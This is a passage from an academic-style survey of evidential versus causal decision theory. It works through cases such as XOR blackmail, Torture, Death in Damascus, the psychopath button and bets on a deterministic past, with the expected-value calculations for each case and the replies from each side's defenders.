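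A successful counterexample to EDT would not establish CDT. Egan accepts that the smoking lesion counts against EDT, but argues that CDT gives bad advice in other cases. A two-boxer who appeals to the lesion must also show that it is analogous to Newcomb's problem, which one-boxers who would smoke deny. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the tickle defence and ratifiability each produce a version of EDT that recommends smoking. They still believe that the lesion points to a basic weakness in EDT, but they rest their case against EDT on problems such as XOR blackmail, where neither remedy helps.

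## Verdicts on cases that self-knowledge does not cure: XOR blackmail and Torture

The smoking lesion counts against EDT only if agents fail to notice something about themselves, such as an urge to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares find the case so confused that they recommend abandoning it. Critics of EDT now rely more on cases in which EDT gives bad advice even to agents who know all of their own beliefs and desires. The most important of these are XOR blackmail and Torture, in which EDT recommends paying for good news about something the payment cannot affect. Two smaller cases show how EDT can go wrong when an agent has beliefs about their own choice.

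### Beliefs about one's own choice

Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100 and is certain they will take the $1. EDT can't assign a value to taking the $100, because the agent gives that action a probability of zero, so the agent takes the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the general point to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who noted in 1977 that sufficiently extreme beliefs about one's own choice can make a follower of EDT do anything.

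EDT's defenders usually reply that nobody should be completely certain of what they will do. At the very least, a cosmic ray might strike the agent's brain and cause them to take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares designed the cosmic ray problem to show that this small doubt is not enough. The agent again chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make them do the opposite of what they otherwise would. If they learn this has happened, they must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

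An agent who is almost sure that they take the $1 unless a ray strikes will see taking the $100 as a sign of a ray, and therefore of a net loss of $900, so EDT recommends the $1. The agent's belief is also accurate, since they do take the $1 except when a ray strikes.

The opposite belief would also have confirmed itself. If the agent is almost sure that they will take the $100 unless a ray strikes, taking the $1 is a sign of a ray, so EDT values it at $1 − $1,000 = −$999 and recommends the $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, EDT recommends the $1 only to agents who think their chance of choosing the $100 without a ray is below about nine in a million. Jeffrey's ratifiability test does not settle which option to take, because each looks best to someone who has already decided on it.

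Under CDT, the agent's expectations make no difference. The agent cannot affect whether a ray strikes, so taking the $100 is always worth $99 more. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares argues more generally that a follower of CDT who is told that they take the $100 only when a ray strikes will take it and prove the statement false. A follower of EDT who believes the same statement will make it true. Soares thinks the whole purpose of a decision procedure is to make bad outcomes impossible, or at least very unlikely.

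A defender of EDT could blame the belief, since an agent has no reason to expect to turn down $99 for nothing. But the belief is true of any agent who holds it, and a record of the agent's past choices would support it. The better defence is that the problem affects only agents who are nearly certain what they will do, since an agent with even modest doubts takes the $100. XOR blackmail is more serious because EDT gives the bad advice to every agent who isn't already certain of refusing.

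### XOR blackmail

Benya Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT* (2014) contains an early version of XOR blackmail, devised with Soares. Fallenstein was uncomfortable with using the smoking lesion against EDT because an AI system would know its own goals, and so could use the tickle defence. In Yudkowsky and Soares's later version, the agent is a homeowner.

The homeowner has heard a rumour that their house has termites, which would cost them $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She also forecasts whether the homeowner would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

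- The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay.
- The house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay.

The letter explains this rule. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. Yudkowsky objects in the online entry *termite dilemma* that this isn't blackmail in the usual sense. The predictor did not put the termites there and is not threatening to do anything.

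Suppose that the letter arrives and that the predictor is never wrong. If the homeowner pays, the house must be free of termites, and if the homeowner refuses, it must have them. Under EDT, this gives:

V(paying) = −1,000

V(refusing) = −1,000,000

EDT recommends paying. Under CDT, the homeowner has some probability p that the house has termites, and uses it for both actions:

U(paying) = −1,000,000p − 1,000

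U(refusing) = −1,000,000p

CDT recommends refusing, whatever the value of p. A homeowner who is sure they will refuse will infer from the letter that they have termites, but paying would still add $1,000 to their losses.

The calculation looks different before any letter has arrived. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of termites. What happens then depends on the state of the house and on how the homeowner would respond to a letter:

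| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Expected loss of someone who would pay = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,990

Expected loss of someone who would refuse = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Being willing to pay therefore costs the homeowner $990 on average. It does not prevent termites, and it ensures that a demand for money arrives whenever the house has none.

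With other figures, the cost can be enormous. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses Fallenstein's original story, in which an artificial agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly demands $100 million under the same kind of rule. Once the message arrives, EDT recommends paying, so as to lose $100 million instead of $150 million. Before it arrives, an agent that would refuse expects to lose $600,000, and one that would pay expects to lose $100.2 million. Fallenstein notes that the researcher could have sold the agent the information about the scandal instead, but not for much, because a scandal was so unlikely.

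The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. Soares says in the MIRI exchange that the case works with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and probably with one who is right only 51% of the time if termites are expensive enough compared with the fee. Suppose the homeowner has a 1% chance of termites and the predictor is right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers. Given the letter, the probability of termites is about 0.01% for someone who pays and 50% for someone who refuses. Paying then has an expected cost of about $1,100, and refusing about $500,000. With these figures, EDT recommends paying if the predictor is right more than about 51.3% of the time.

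### Why self-knowledge does not help

The tickle defence requires that the agent can notice something, like the urge to smoke. In XOR blackmail, no feature of the homeowner's psychology is connected with termites, so among homeowners in general, those who would pay are no less likely to have them. Paying and termites are correlated only among people who receive the letter, because of the predictor's rule for sending it. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a homeowner with perfect self-knowledge would still pay.

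In the comments on Fallenstein's post, Demski tries to apply the defence anyway. If the trading agent recognizes that it is the kind of agent that pays, it might assume that the researcher forecast payment, even when it imagines refusing. Refusing would then no longer be a sign of a scandal, so the agent would refuse, contradicting what it had recognized about itself. Demski finds this reasoning implausible, because an agent that imagines refusing will probably also imagine that the researcher predicted the refusal.

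Demski then considers a more formal agent, which does the opposite of anything it can prove it will do. This rule, known as the chicken rule, prevents the agent from becoming certain of its choice, which would leave it unable to evaluate the alternatives. The agent knows that the forecast is correct but doesn't know what was predicted. If it follows EDT, it still pays.

The ratifiability test doesn't help either if the predictor is never wrong about what the homeowner does. Whether a homeowner who has received the letter has decided to pay or to refuse, they will believe that actually paying would mean no termites and that not paying would mean termites. Paying looks better by $999,000 either way, so it is the only ratifiable option.

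This result depends on the predictor foreseeing both what the homeowner decides and any failure to carry out that decision. Suppose instead that she foresees only the decision, and that such failures occasionally happen. A homeowner who has received the letter and decided to pay can then be sure that the house is sound, whether or not the payment goes through, while one who has decided to refuse can be sure that it has termites. Refusing saves $1,000 either way, so it is now the only ratifiable option.

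A defender of EDT could therefore use ratifiability to resist some versions of the case, but would then have to give up one-boxing too. As Fallenstein says, the same mechanism leads EDT's followers to pay the researcher and to one-box.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the only way to stop an agent that follows EDT from paying is to make it certain that it will refuse, so that it cannot evaluate paying at all. They cite a 2007 argument by Joyce against defending EDT this way. If EDT gives good results only after someone else has identified the best action and convinced the agent that it will take that action, then EDT isn't what identifies the best action.

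### Are payers better off?

EDT's defenders reply that the homeowner has already received the letter. Among people who receive it, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Average losses calculated before any letters are sent include people who never receive one, and the homeowner knows they are not one of those people.

The problem with this reply is that willingness to pay helps determine who receives a letter. Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, with termites in 100 houses in each group. The predictor writes to the 9,900 payers whose houses are sound and the 100 refusers whose houses have termites. Comparing only the people who receive letters therefore compares payers in sound houses with refusers in infested ones. Counting everyone in each group, the payers lose $109.9 million and the refusers lose $100 million.

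The payers' advantage disappears if we compare people whose houses are in the same condition. If the house has termites, payers and refusers both lose $1,000,000. If it has none, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose nothing.

A committed defender of EDT can still insist that rational agents use all of their evidence, including the letter, and choose the action that goes with the best results given that evidence. This is consistent, but before the letter comes, EDT itself favours refusing. The homeowner would then welcome a way to bind themselves to refuse, since V is −10,000 for refusing and −10,990 for paying. Demski notes that a trading agent with advance warning would block the researcher's calls and send the researcher's emails to its spam folder. Fallenstein compares this to a follower of CDT who, before the forecast in Newcomb's problem, would pay for a potion that made them unable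 to lift more than one box. Followers of either theory can therefore want to restrict their later choices, though here the agent wants protection from a demand that would be harmless if they ignored it.

Soares's anonymous correspondent in the MIRI exchange defends paying in a similar way. The correspondent accepts that never paying is the best strategy at the start, but thinks that paying is best once the letter has come. Soares answers that paying never affects whether the house has termites. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter if the house has no termites, and gets no letter if it does. For a homeowner who would refuse, the reverse is true. The probability of termites is the same for both, so being willing to pay the $1,000 changes only when the letter comes.

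In Soares's argument, the homeowner reasons as if the letter had not yet ruled anything out, which is the approach of policy-based theories. But refusing doesn't require such a theory. A follower of CDT takes the letter fully into account and still refuses, because paying won't remove any termites.

### Torture

XOR blackmail still involves an unusually good predictor, and some people think such cases are too strange to be informative. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) present a case called Torture, which needs only an agent who can predict their own behaviour.

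They think Newcomb's problem is a poor illustration of Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news. FDT also recommends one-boxing, though not because one-boxing is good news. Critics need a case where EDT's advice is more plainly unreasonable and rival theories don't share it.

In Torture, a criminal organization has abducted a man named John. His captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually release him unharmed. If it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds of the following procedure:

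- A light flashes red or green. It is 90% reliable, so red has a 90% chance after tails and a 10% chance after heads.
- If the light is green, John has nothing to decide.
- If it is red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it will certainly flash red in any later round.
- His captors then erase his memory of the round.

John sees a red light and does not know which round he is in. He is certain that he will make the same choice whenever he sees a red light. Paying in the second round achieves nothing, since there is no later round. He cares a little about money and far more about avoiding torture.

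He clearly shouldn't pay, because the coin has already landed and rigging a light will not change it. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep the dollar.

Under EDT, John considers what each choice would indicate. If he doesn't pay, the red light is an ordinary 90% reliable signal, and his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, he pays every time he sees red, so the sequence of lights must be either red-red or green-red. After red-red, the probability of torture is 0.9, because the second flash was certain to be red and so carries no information. After green-red, the probability is 0.5, because the two lights are equally reliable and point in opposite directions. John cannot tell which sequence he is in, so his overall probability of torture is between 0.5 and 0.9.

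Paying therefore comes with a lower probability of torture than not paying, and EDT recommends it if John cares enough about the difference.

### Self-locating uncertainty

To find how large the difference is, John has to deal with self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who one is or what time it is. Whether this is round 1 or round 2 is a fact about John's position in the world, unlike the coin result, which is a fact about what the world is like.

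Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of uncertainty interact. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters toss a fair coin and put someone to sleep. They wake her on Monday if the coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the Monday waking before Tuesday. Halfers hold that her probability of heads when she wakes should be one half, and thirders that it should be one third.

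The Relevance Limiting Thesis would correct EDT's verdict in the original version of Torture. Under this thesis, evidence about one's own position should not change one's beliefs about what the world is like. When John sees a red light, all he learns about the world is that he sees red at least once, which rules out only the sequence green-green. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that the probability of torture is then 0.495/0.59, or about 0.84, whether or not John pays. Since paying is no longer evidence against torture, EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

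Most specialists reject the thesis, and Isaacs and Levinstein describe one of its odd consequences. In their example, a sequence of green, green and red replaces the green flash, and a sequence of green, red and red replaces the red flash. Seeing a green light should still be some evidence of heads. But John is certain to see at least one green and one red, so the thesis implies that no single flash is evidence of anything.

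Isaacs and Levinstein also adapt a trick from Michael Titelbaum that makes the dispute irrelevant. The captors toss a second fair coin to decide whether the light is bright in round 1 and dim in round 2, or the other way round. John never has the same experience twice, so seeing a dim red light rules out every sequence that doesn't contain one. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the coins, unlike the number of awakenings in Sleeping Beauty. John's uncertainty about the round is then no more puzzling than ordinary uncertainty about the time, and the main theories of self-locating belief have the same implications for what he should think.

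Suppose that John sees a dim red light, and that he treats bright and dim red lights alike. Imagine 400 abductions, with 100 for each combination of the two coin results. This is how often he would see a dim red light:

| | If he pays | If he does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, dim light in round 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Tails, dim light in round 2 | 99 | 90 |
| Heads, dim light in round 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Heads, dim light in round 2 | 19 | 10 |
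| Total | 218 | 200 |
| Share in which the coin landed tails | 86.7% | 90% |

In 90 of these 100 abductions, John sees a bright red light in round 1 and pays, so he is certain to see a dim red one in round 2. In the other 10, he sees green first, and the unrigged light then flashes red 9 times, which brings the total to 99.

Paying lowers John's probability of torture from 0.9 to about 0.867. Since his payments come to at most $2, EDT recommends paying if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

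Yet paying does not reduce the amount of torture. The coin lands tails in 200 of the 400 abductions in both columns. Paying adds 18 sightings of a dim red light, half after heads and half after tails. Most of the original sightings came after tails, so the extra ones make a sighting weaker evidence of torture. As Isaacs and Levinstein put it, followers of EDT suffer fewer tortures per sighting of a red light only because they produce more sightings.

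XOR blackmail has the same structure. Payers receive far more letters than refusers, which is why a letter is better news for them, but they have termites just as often. In Torture too, EDT would have opposed paying if John had chosen a plan before the first light. Planning to pay would have left the probability of torture at 50% and cost him $1.09 on average.

The version with bright and dim lights also assumes that John's choice on seeing a dim light is evidence about his choice on seeing a bright one. If he sees a dim red light, his current payment can't have caused it. His prospects are better if he pays only because paying is evidence of how he would respond, or has already responded, to a bright light. Without that evidence, his probability of torture would be the same whether or not he paid, and EDT would advise against paying.

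*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) relies on a similar assumption in an argument about losing bets, namely that an agent's action is evidence about what they would do in situations where their information is different but "symmetric". This assumption seems reasonable in John's case, since he has no reason to care about the brightness of the light. The original version of Torture avoids it, because both red lights look identical, but requires John to reject the Relevance Limiting Thesis.

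Self-locating uncertainty can also arise in XOR blackmail if the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the homeowner. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that people in such cases cannot know whether they are the real person or the simulation, and that this makes their reasoning "more updateless", meaning that they reason from a more impartial position, before they know which of the two they are.

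Suppose that the predictor always runs one simulation, in which the homeowner sees the letter whether or not the real house has termites, and that the real and simulated homeowners choose alike. Under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, seeing the letter is then no evidence about termites, so their probability stays at 1% for both choices. The expected losses are $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, and EDT recommends refusing. If the homeowner instead reasons like a thirder and gives double weight to the possibilities in which both the real and the simulated homeowner see a letter, the probability of termites is about 0.5% given paying and 2% given refusing, and EDT still recommends paying. The simulation therefore corrects EDT's recommendation under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, which most specialists reject, but not under thirder reasoning.

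### Replies on behalf of EDT

Defenders of EDT do not seem to have published a reply to Torture, but Isaacs and Levinstein anticipate several. Some philosophers regard memory loss as a failure of rationality, and might not expect a theory of rational choice to work in cases that involve it. Giving John a twin instead of a second round would avoid this objection, with both twins certain that they will make the same choice.

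Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the tickle defence fails because the correlation is between John's actual choices, not between any urges or beliefs he might notice beforehand. This is plausible given the stipulation that he always makes the same choice in both rounds. If he merely tended to have the same urges in both rounds, noticing his present urge could give him all the available evidence about his earlier choice, and paying would add none. Isaacs and Levinstein say that complete certainty isn't necessary, but the present choice must still be evidence about the other one after John has taken his urges into account.

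They concede more on ratifiability, accepting that requiring actions to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's verdict. If John assumes he has decided to pay, he will believe that he also decided to pay on any earlier red light. Accidentally failing to hand over the dollar now would not change what he did before, so he would keep both the good news and the dollar. If he assumes he has decided not to pay, paying by accident would waste a dollar. Not paying is therefore the only ratifiable option, provided a slip in one round is no evidence of a slip in the other.

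Isaacs and Levinstein find this response unconvincing. Ratifiability requirements sometimes rule out every available action, and they are arguing against classic EDT, which has no such requirement.

Another reply concerns the word "ostrich", which Lewis used in his charge against EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, prefers a narrow definition, on which a theory is ostrich-like if it recommends directly manipulating one's beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because John would assess it using his present beliefs, which give him no reason to think that people who take such pills are less likely to face torture.

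Paying to rig the light differs from taking the pill because John's present probability of torture is lower on the assumption that he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed about the pill, but they maintain that paying is a mistake, whatever we call it, and that EDT recommends it only because of its value as news.

They also distinguish Torture from cases where EDT recommends paying to avoid information that would change a later choice. Paying in those cases at least gives the agent some protection against a decision they would now regret. John has no later decision to guard against, and his dollar buys only evidence that he may have paid before.

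Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that predicts customers' migraines and warns them the day before. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. EDT wouldn't recommend paying this fee in advance, since the customer would have just as many migraines. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that they had paid the fee. John is in a similar position when he sees the red light, except that paying again now would give him the welcome evidence about his past.

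## Verdicts on cases against causal decision theory

CDT gives good advice in XOR blackmail and Torture because it ignores the evidence an action provides about things it cannot affect. Its critics describe cases in which ignoring this evidence seems just as foolish as paying the blackmailer. In most of these cases, choosing an option gives the agent strong evidence that a different option would have been better.

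### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced the best-known case in 1978. An agent in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for them tomorrow. They can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. Death chose one of the two cities yesterday, after forecasting where the agent would be, and cannot change his plans. The agent will survive only if they are in the city Death did not choose. Suppose that Death's forecasts are right 99% of the time, whichever city people choose, and that the agent values survival at $1,000 and dying at $0.

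CDT's advice then depends on what the agent expects to do. Let a be the agent's probability that they will go to Aleppo. The probability that Death is going there is 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a), which simplifies to 0.01 + 0.98a. The agent can't affect Death's plans, so CDT uses this figure for both options:

U(Aleppo) = 1,000 × (0.99 − 0.98a) = 990 − 980a

U(Damascus) = 1,000 × (0.01 + 0.98a) = 10 + 980a

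If the agent is sure they will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 10 and Damascus 990, so CDT recommends staying in Damascus. If they are sure they will stay, the values are reversed and CDT recommends leaving. Neither choice is therefore ratifiable. The cities have equal value only if the agent thinks staying and leaving are equally likely.

Under EDT, each city offers a 1% chance of survival and is worth 10, whatever the agent expects to do. The agent is therefore indifferent between the cities, which seems reasonable.

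In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) break the tie by making the journey to Aleppo cost $1. Under EDT, staying is still worth 10 but leaving is now worth 9, so EDT recommends staying. If the agent's probability of leaving is below about 49.95%, CDT recommends paying for the journey.

### Deliberating until credences settle

Defenders of CDT reply that the agent should not act on their first calculation. Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) developed versions of this reply from a model of deliberation that Skyrms published in 1990. When one option looks better, agents who regard themselves as rational should become more confident, though not certain, that they will take it. This changes their beliefs about where Death is going, so they should score the options again. They repeat the process until their credences, or degrees of belief, stop changing.

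Levinstein and Soares work through an example in which Death is never wrong and the agent starts out 90% confident of staying. At first, staying is worth $100 and leaving is worth $899, so the agent becomes more confident of leaving, which makes leaving less attractive. The process ends when the two options have equal value, with the agent 50.05% confident of staying.

The reply's supporters disagree about what should happen next. Joyce permits either action. Arntzenius thinks CDT settles only what the agent should believe at this point, not which action is rational. Levinstein and Soares want a decision theory to guide action, so they find Arntzenius's answer unattractive. They object to Joyce's answer because it allows an agent to pay $1 to travel to Aleppo, knowing they will die there, when they could have died in Damascus for free.

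A wasted dollar hardly matters to someone who is about to die, so this version of the case is not a strong objection to CDT. In two other versions, an agent who follows CDT's advice loses much more.

### A random coin and a mountain

Ahmed devised the first of them in 2014. Travel is free again, but the agent can buy a truly random coin for $1 and use it to choose between the cities. Death can foresee whether the agent will buy the coin, but not how it will land. If they don't buy it, his forecast is certain to be right.

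Buying the coin gives the agent a 50% chance of survival. EDT assigns a value of 499 to buying it and 0 to choosing a city without it, so EDT recommends buying.

Under CDT the coin is also worth 499, because wherever Death is going, the coin has a 50% chance of sending the agent to the other city. But the values of the two cities always add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is worth 500 or more. CDT therefore recommends against the coin, however long the agent deliberates, and an agent who follows this advice is certain to die.

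A defender of CDT can correctly point out that using the coin never does better than going straight to the city Death has not chosen. But the agent cannot identify that city, because Death will be in whichever one they pick.

In an earlier conference version of the paper, Soares and Levinstein (2017) allow that some other form of CDT might recommend the coin. They regard Death on Olympus as a more general counterexample. In this case, the agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies on Olympus gets to talk to the gods, which the agent values at $1,501. Dying there is therefore worth $500 overall, and surviving there is worth −$1.

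| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Death is never wrong, so climbing is worth 500 under EDT and each city is worth 0, and EDT recommends climbing. But both cities causally dominate the mountain, since each is better wherever Death is going. Every standard version of CDT therefore rules out climbing, and its followers die in one of the cities with nothing. Levinstein and Soares conclude that the best option can be causally dominated.

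A committed two-boxer may be unmoved. One-boxing is causally dominated too, and when the predictor is never wrong, everyone who one-boxes does better than everyone who two-boxes. Someone who has accepted this in Newcomb's problem can accept the same in Death on Olympus. But two-boxing is ratifiable, while no option in Death on Olympus is. An agent who has decided on either city expects to do better in the other, and one who has decided to climb expects to do better in either city. So CDT's followers can't be content with their choice there by their own standard, as they can in Newcomb's problem.

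### The psychopath button

Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* contains a case with no predictor. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would far rather live with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose that pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and that not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 91% chance that he is a psychopath if he presses, and a 1% chance if he doesn't. Under EDT:

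V(pressing) = 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × (−90) = −81

V(not pressing) = 0

EDT recommends leaving the button alone. Under CDT, Paul uses a single probability p that he is a psychopath, because pressing the button won't turn him into one:

U(pressing) = 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

CDT favours pressing whenever p is below 10%. If Paul initially thinks there is only a 1% chance that he will press, p is 1.9% and pressing is worth 8.1. CDT then seems to favour an act that will almost certainly kill him.

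Causalists reply that Paul should keep deliberating. The more he expects to press, the more confident he becomes that he is a psychopath, and the less he wants to press. If b is his probability of pressing, then p, his probability of being a psychopath, is 0.01 + 0.9b. His credences settle when b and p are both 10%, where pressing and not pressing are each worth 0. In a blog post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz therefore denies that a rational follower of CDT would decide to press. He argues that Paul should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath. Ahmed discusses a similar reply, but treats it as an alternative to CDT and argues that it fails.

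Soares and Levinstein think the reply brings CDT close to the right answer, since Paul ends up fairly confident that he won't press. But he still might, and if he presses with a probability of 10%, to match his credence, his average payoff is about 8 lower than if he had refrained.

They illustrate this problem with one of Joyce's own examples, Murder Lesion, in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that strengthens people's nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those who have it, 80% shoot, and they always miss, which angers the despot. Of everyone else, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Shooting is worth −30 to an agent with the lesion and 10 to one without it, and not shooting is worth 0.

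Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooting is worth about −16.7 under EDT, which recommends against it. Under CDT, shooting is worth 2 at first, when the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that they have the lesion. Deliberation raises that probability to 25%, which makes shooting worth 0. Soares and Levinstein then imagine that nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and nearly everyone who refrains does not. Followers of CDT who act in line with their credences would still shoot about a quarter of the time and would average −7.5, whereas they would get 0 if they never shot.

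Some philosophers deny that these cases add anything to the argument. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* argues that the button is not a counterexample to CDT, given what defenders of CDT already accept about Newcomb's problem. Even Ahmed, who rejects CDT, argued in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. A two-boxer does already disregard the fact that their choice is bad news, but two-boxing is ratifiable and pressing the button is not.

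### Betting on the past

Ahmed also devised cases that replace the predictor with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. In the draft paper *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on P, the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determines that she will now take Bet 2.

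| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie is certain of determinism, but thinks she is free in the sense that it is worth deliberating about what to do. She has no influence on the laws or the distant past. If p is her probability for P, CDT gives:

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

CDT recommends Bet 1 by a margin of $9, whatever the value of p. But under determinism, P is true if Suzie takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1, so Bet 1 is certain to lose $1 and Bet 2 is certain to win $1. EDT values them at −1 and 1, and so recommends Bet 2.

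This case is another form of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but Ahmed expects it to persuade more people. Everyone he tried it on, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, and the defenders of CDT among them insisted that CDT does not really recommend Bet 1. Belief in determinism is also common among sensible people, while belief in infallible predictors is not. However, Schwarz reports in the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that Bet 1 seems better to him, so far as he has any intuition about the case.

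Ahmed argues that CDT itself requires the table to include winning $10 and losing $10, even though Suzie knows that neither will happen. Followers of CDT consider what would happen if they acted differently. On Lewis's standard account, the past would have been the same until shortly before the action, when a small violation of the actual laws (a "miracle") would have led to the different choice. So if P is true and Suzie were to take Bet 1, she would win $10, and CDT gives this outcome weight.

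Another objection is that Suzie isn't free if determinism is true, so decision theory doesn't apply to her choice. Ahmed replies with a version of the case in which the laws leave some things to chance. Suppose an event in the distant past has an 80% chance of having happened if Suzie takes Bet 2 and a 20% chance if she takes Bet 1. Bet 1 now wins $3 if the event happened and loses $1 if it didn't, while Bet 2 wins $1 if it happened and loses $3 if it didn't. CDT still favours Bet 1, which pays $2 more than Bet 2 whether or not the event happened. Under EDT, Bet 1 has an expected loss of 20 cents and Bet 2 an expected gain of 20 cents. This version avoids the objection, but it also removes the certain loss that made the original case striking. It resembles Newcomb's problem with an 80% reliable predictor, on which opinion is divided.

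### Betting on the laws

Schwarz thinks a related case of Ahmed's is the real challenge to CDT. An agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory of physics, L. They can affirm L or deny it, and care only about saying something true. Surely they should affirm it. EDT recommends this too, provided the choice is no evidence about L, since an agent who is 90% confident in L then has a 90% chance of saying something true by affirming it.

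CDT recommends denying L if it relies on Lewis's account of what would have happened. Suppose the agent thinks they are equally likely to affirm or deny, whether or not L is true:

| Possibility | Probability | Affirming L would be | Denying L would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and the agent will affirm it | 45% | True | True |
| L is true and the agent will deny it | 45% | False | False |
| L is false | 10% | False | True |

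The first two rows are strange. If L is true and determines that the agent will affirm it, denying it would take a miracle, so L would have been false and the denial true. If L is true and determines that the agent will deny it, affirming it would also take a miracle, so L and the affirmation would both have been false. Under CDT, affirming L therefore has a 45% chance of being true and denying it has a 55% chance.

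In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces these cases to a single difficulty. Followers of CDT should hold fixed whatever they cannot affect, including the past and the laws of nature. But under determinism, these together settle what the agent does, so nobody can hold both fixed while considering different choices. On Lewis's account, the laws vary. Letting the past vary instead would give the intuitive answers to both of Ahmed's bets, but in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment (2023) constructs a similar bet in which followers of CDT would then choose the certain loss.

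### Two attempts at repair

Kment's own solution is to score each action on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision can't affect. Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, so it is worth −$1, while Bet 2 is compatible only if P is true, so it is worth $1. More generally, Kment holds that agents should use EDT on the assumption that facts beyond their influence determine their action, and CDT on the assumption that those facts don't. They should then average the two results, weighting each by the probability of its assumption, given that the action is compatible with those facts.

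Kment's theory implies that an agent who is certain that the past and the laws settle their choice should one-box, even if the predictor is fallible, which is a serious drawback for a two-boxer. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the agent believes that the past makes one of the choices 99.99% likely without settling it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 on Kment's theory and two-boxing is worth $501,000. If the agent becomes certain that the past does settle it, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

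Kment replies that the jump occurs because the relevant probabilities jump too. Once the agent is certain that the past settles their choice, one-boxing is compatible with the past only if they are in fact going to one-box, and in that case the box is 99% likely to be full. This explains how the theory produces the jump, but it won't reassure anyone who doubts that so small a change in belief should reverse the advice.

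In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) try to avoid the problem without giving up two-boxing. In their "selective" version of CDT, the agent first crosses out any outcome they are certain would violate the laws of nature. For each action, the agent then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states and applies CDT's usual formula. Suzie crosses out winning $10 and losing $10, so she takes Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent has nothing to cross out, so they two-box.

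In one example, Simone is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. A bet on H wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. But she knows that if H is true, the laws of nature guarantee that she will turn the bet down. At her present credence, the bet is worth $9,899.90 under CDT. Under both EDT and selective CDT it is worth −$10, because she could win the car only by breaking those laws. If she deliberated in Joyce's way, she would end up indifferent between betting and not betting, which is still wrong if she clearly shouldn't bet.

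Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel answer such cases differently, arguing that the agent is not really making a decision. Joyce argues that if an agent could not have done otherwise, they could not have done better. Sandgren and Williamson object that people in these situations can still need different advice. Suppose an agent believes in determinism and knows that one bet is certain to win $100, while another will win $200 or lose $100 depending on which of two hypotheses about the past is true. An agent nearly sure of the favourable hypothesis should take the second bet, but one nearly sure of the other hypothesis should not.

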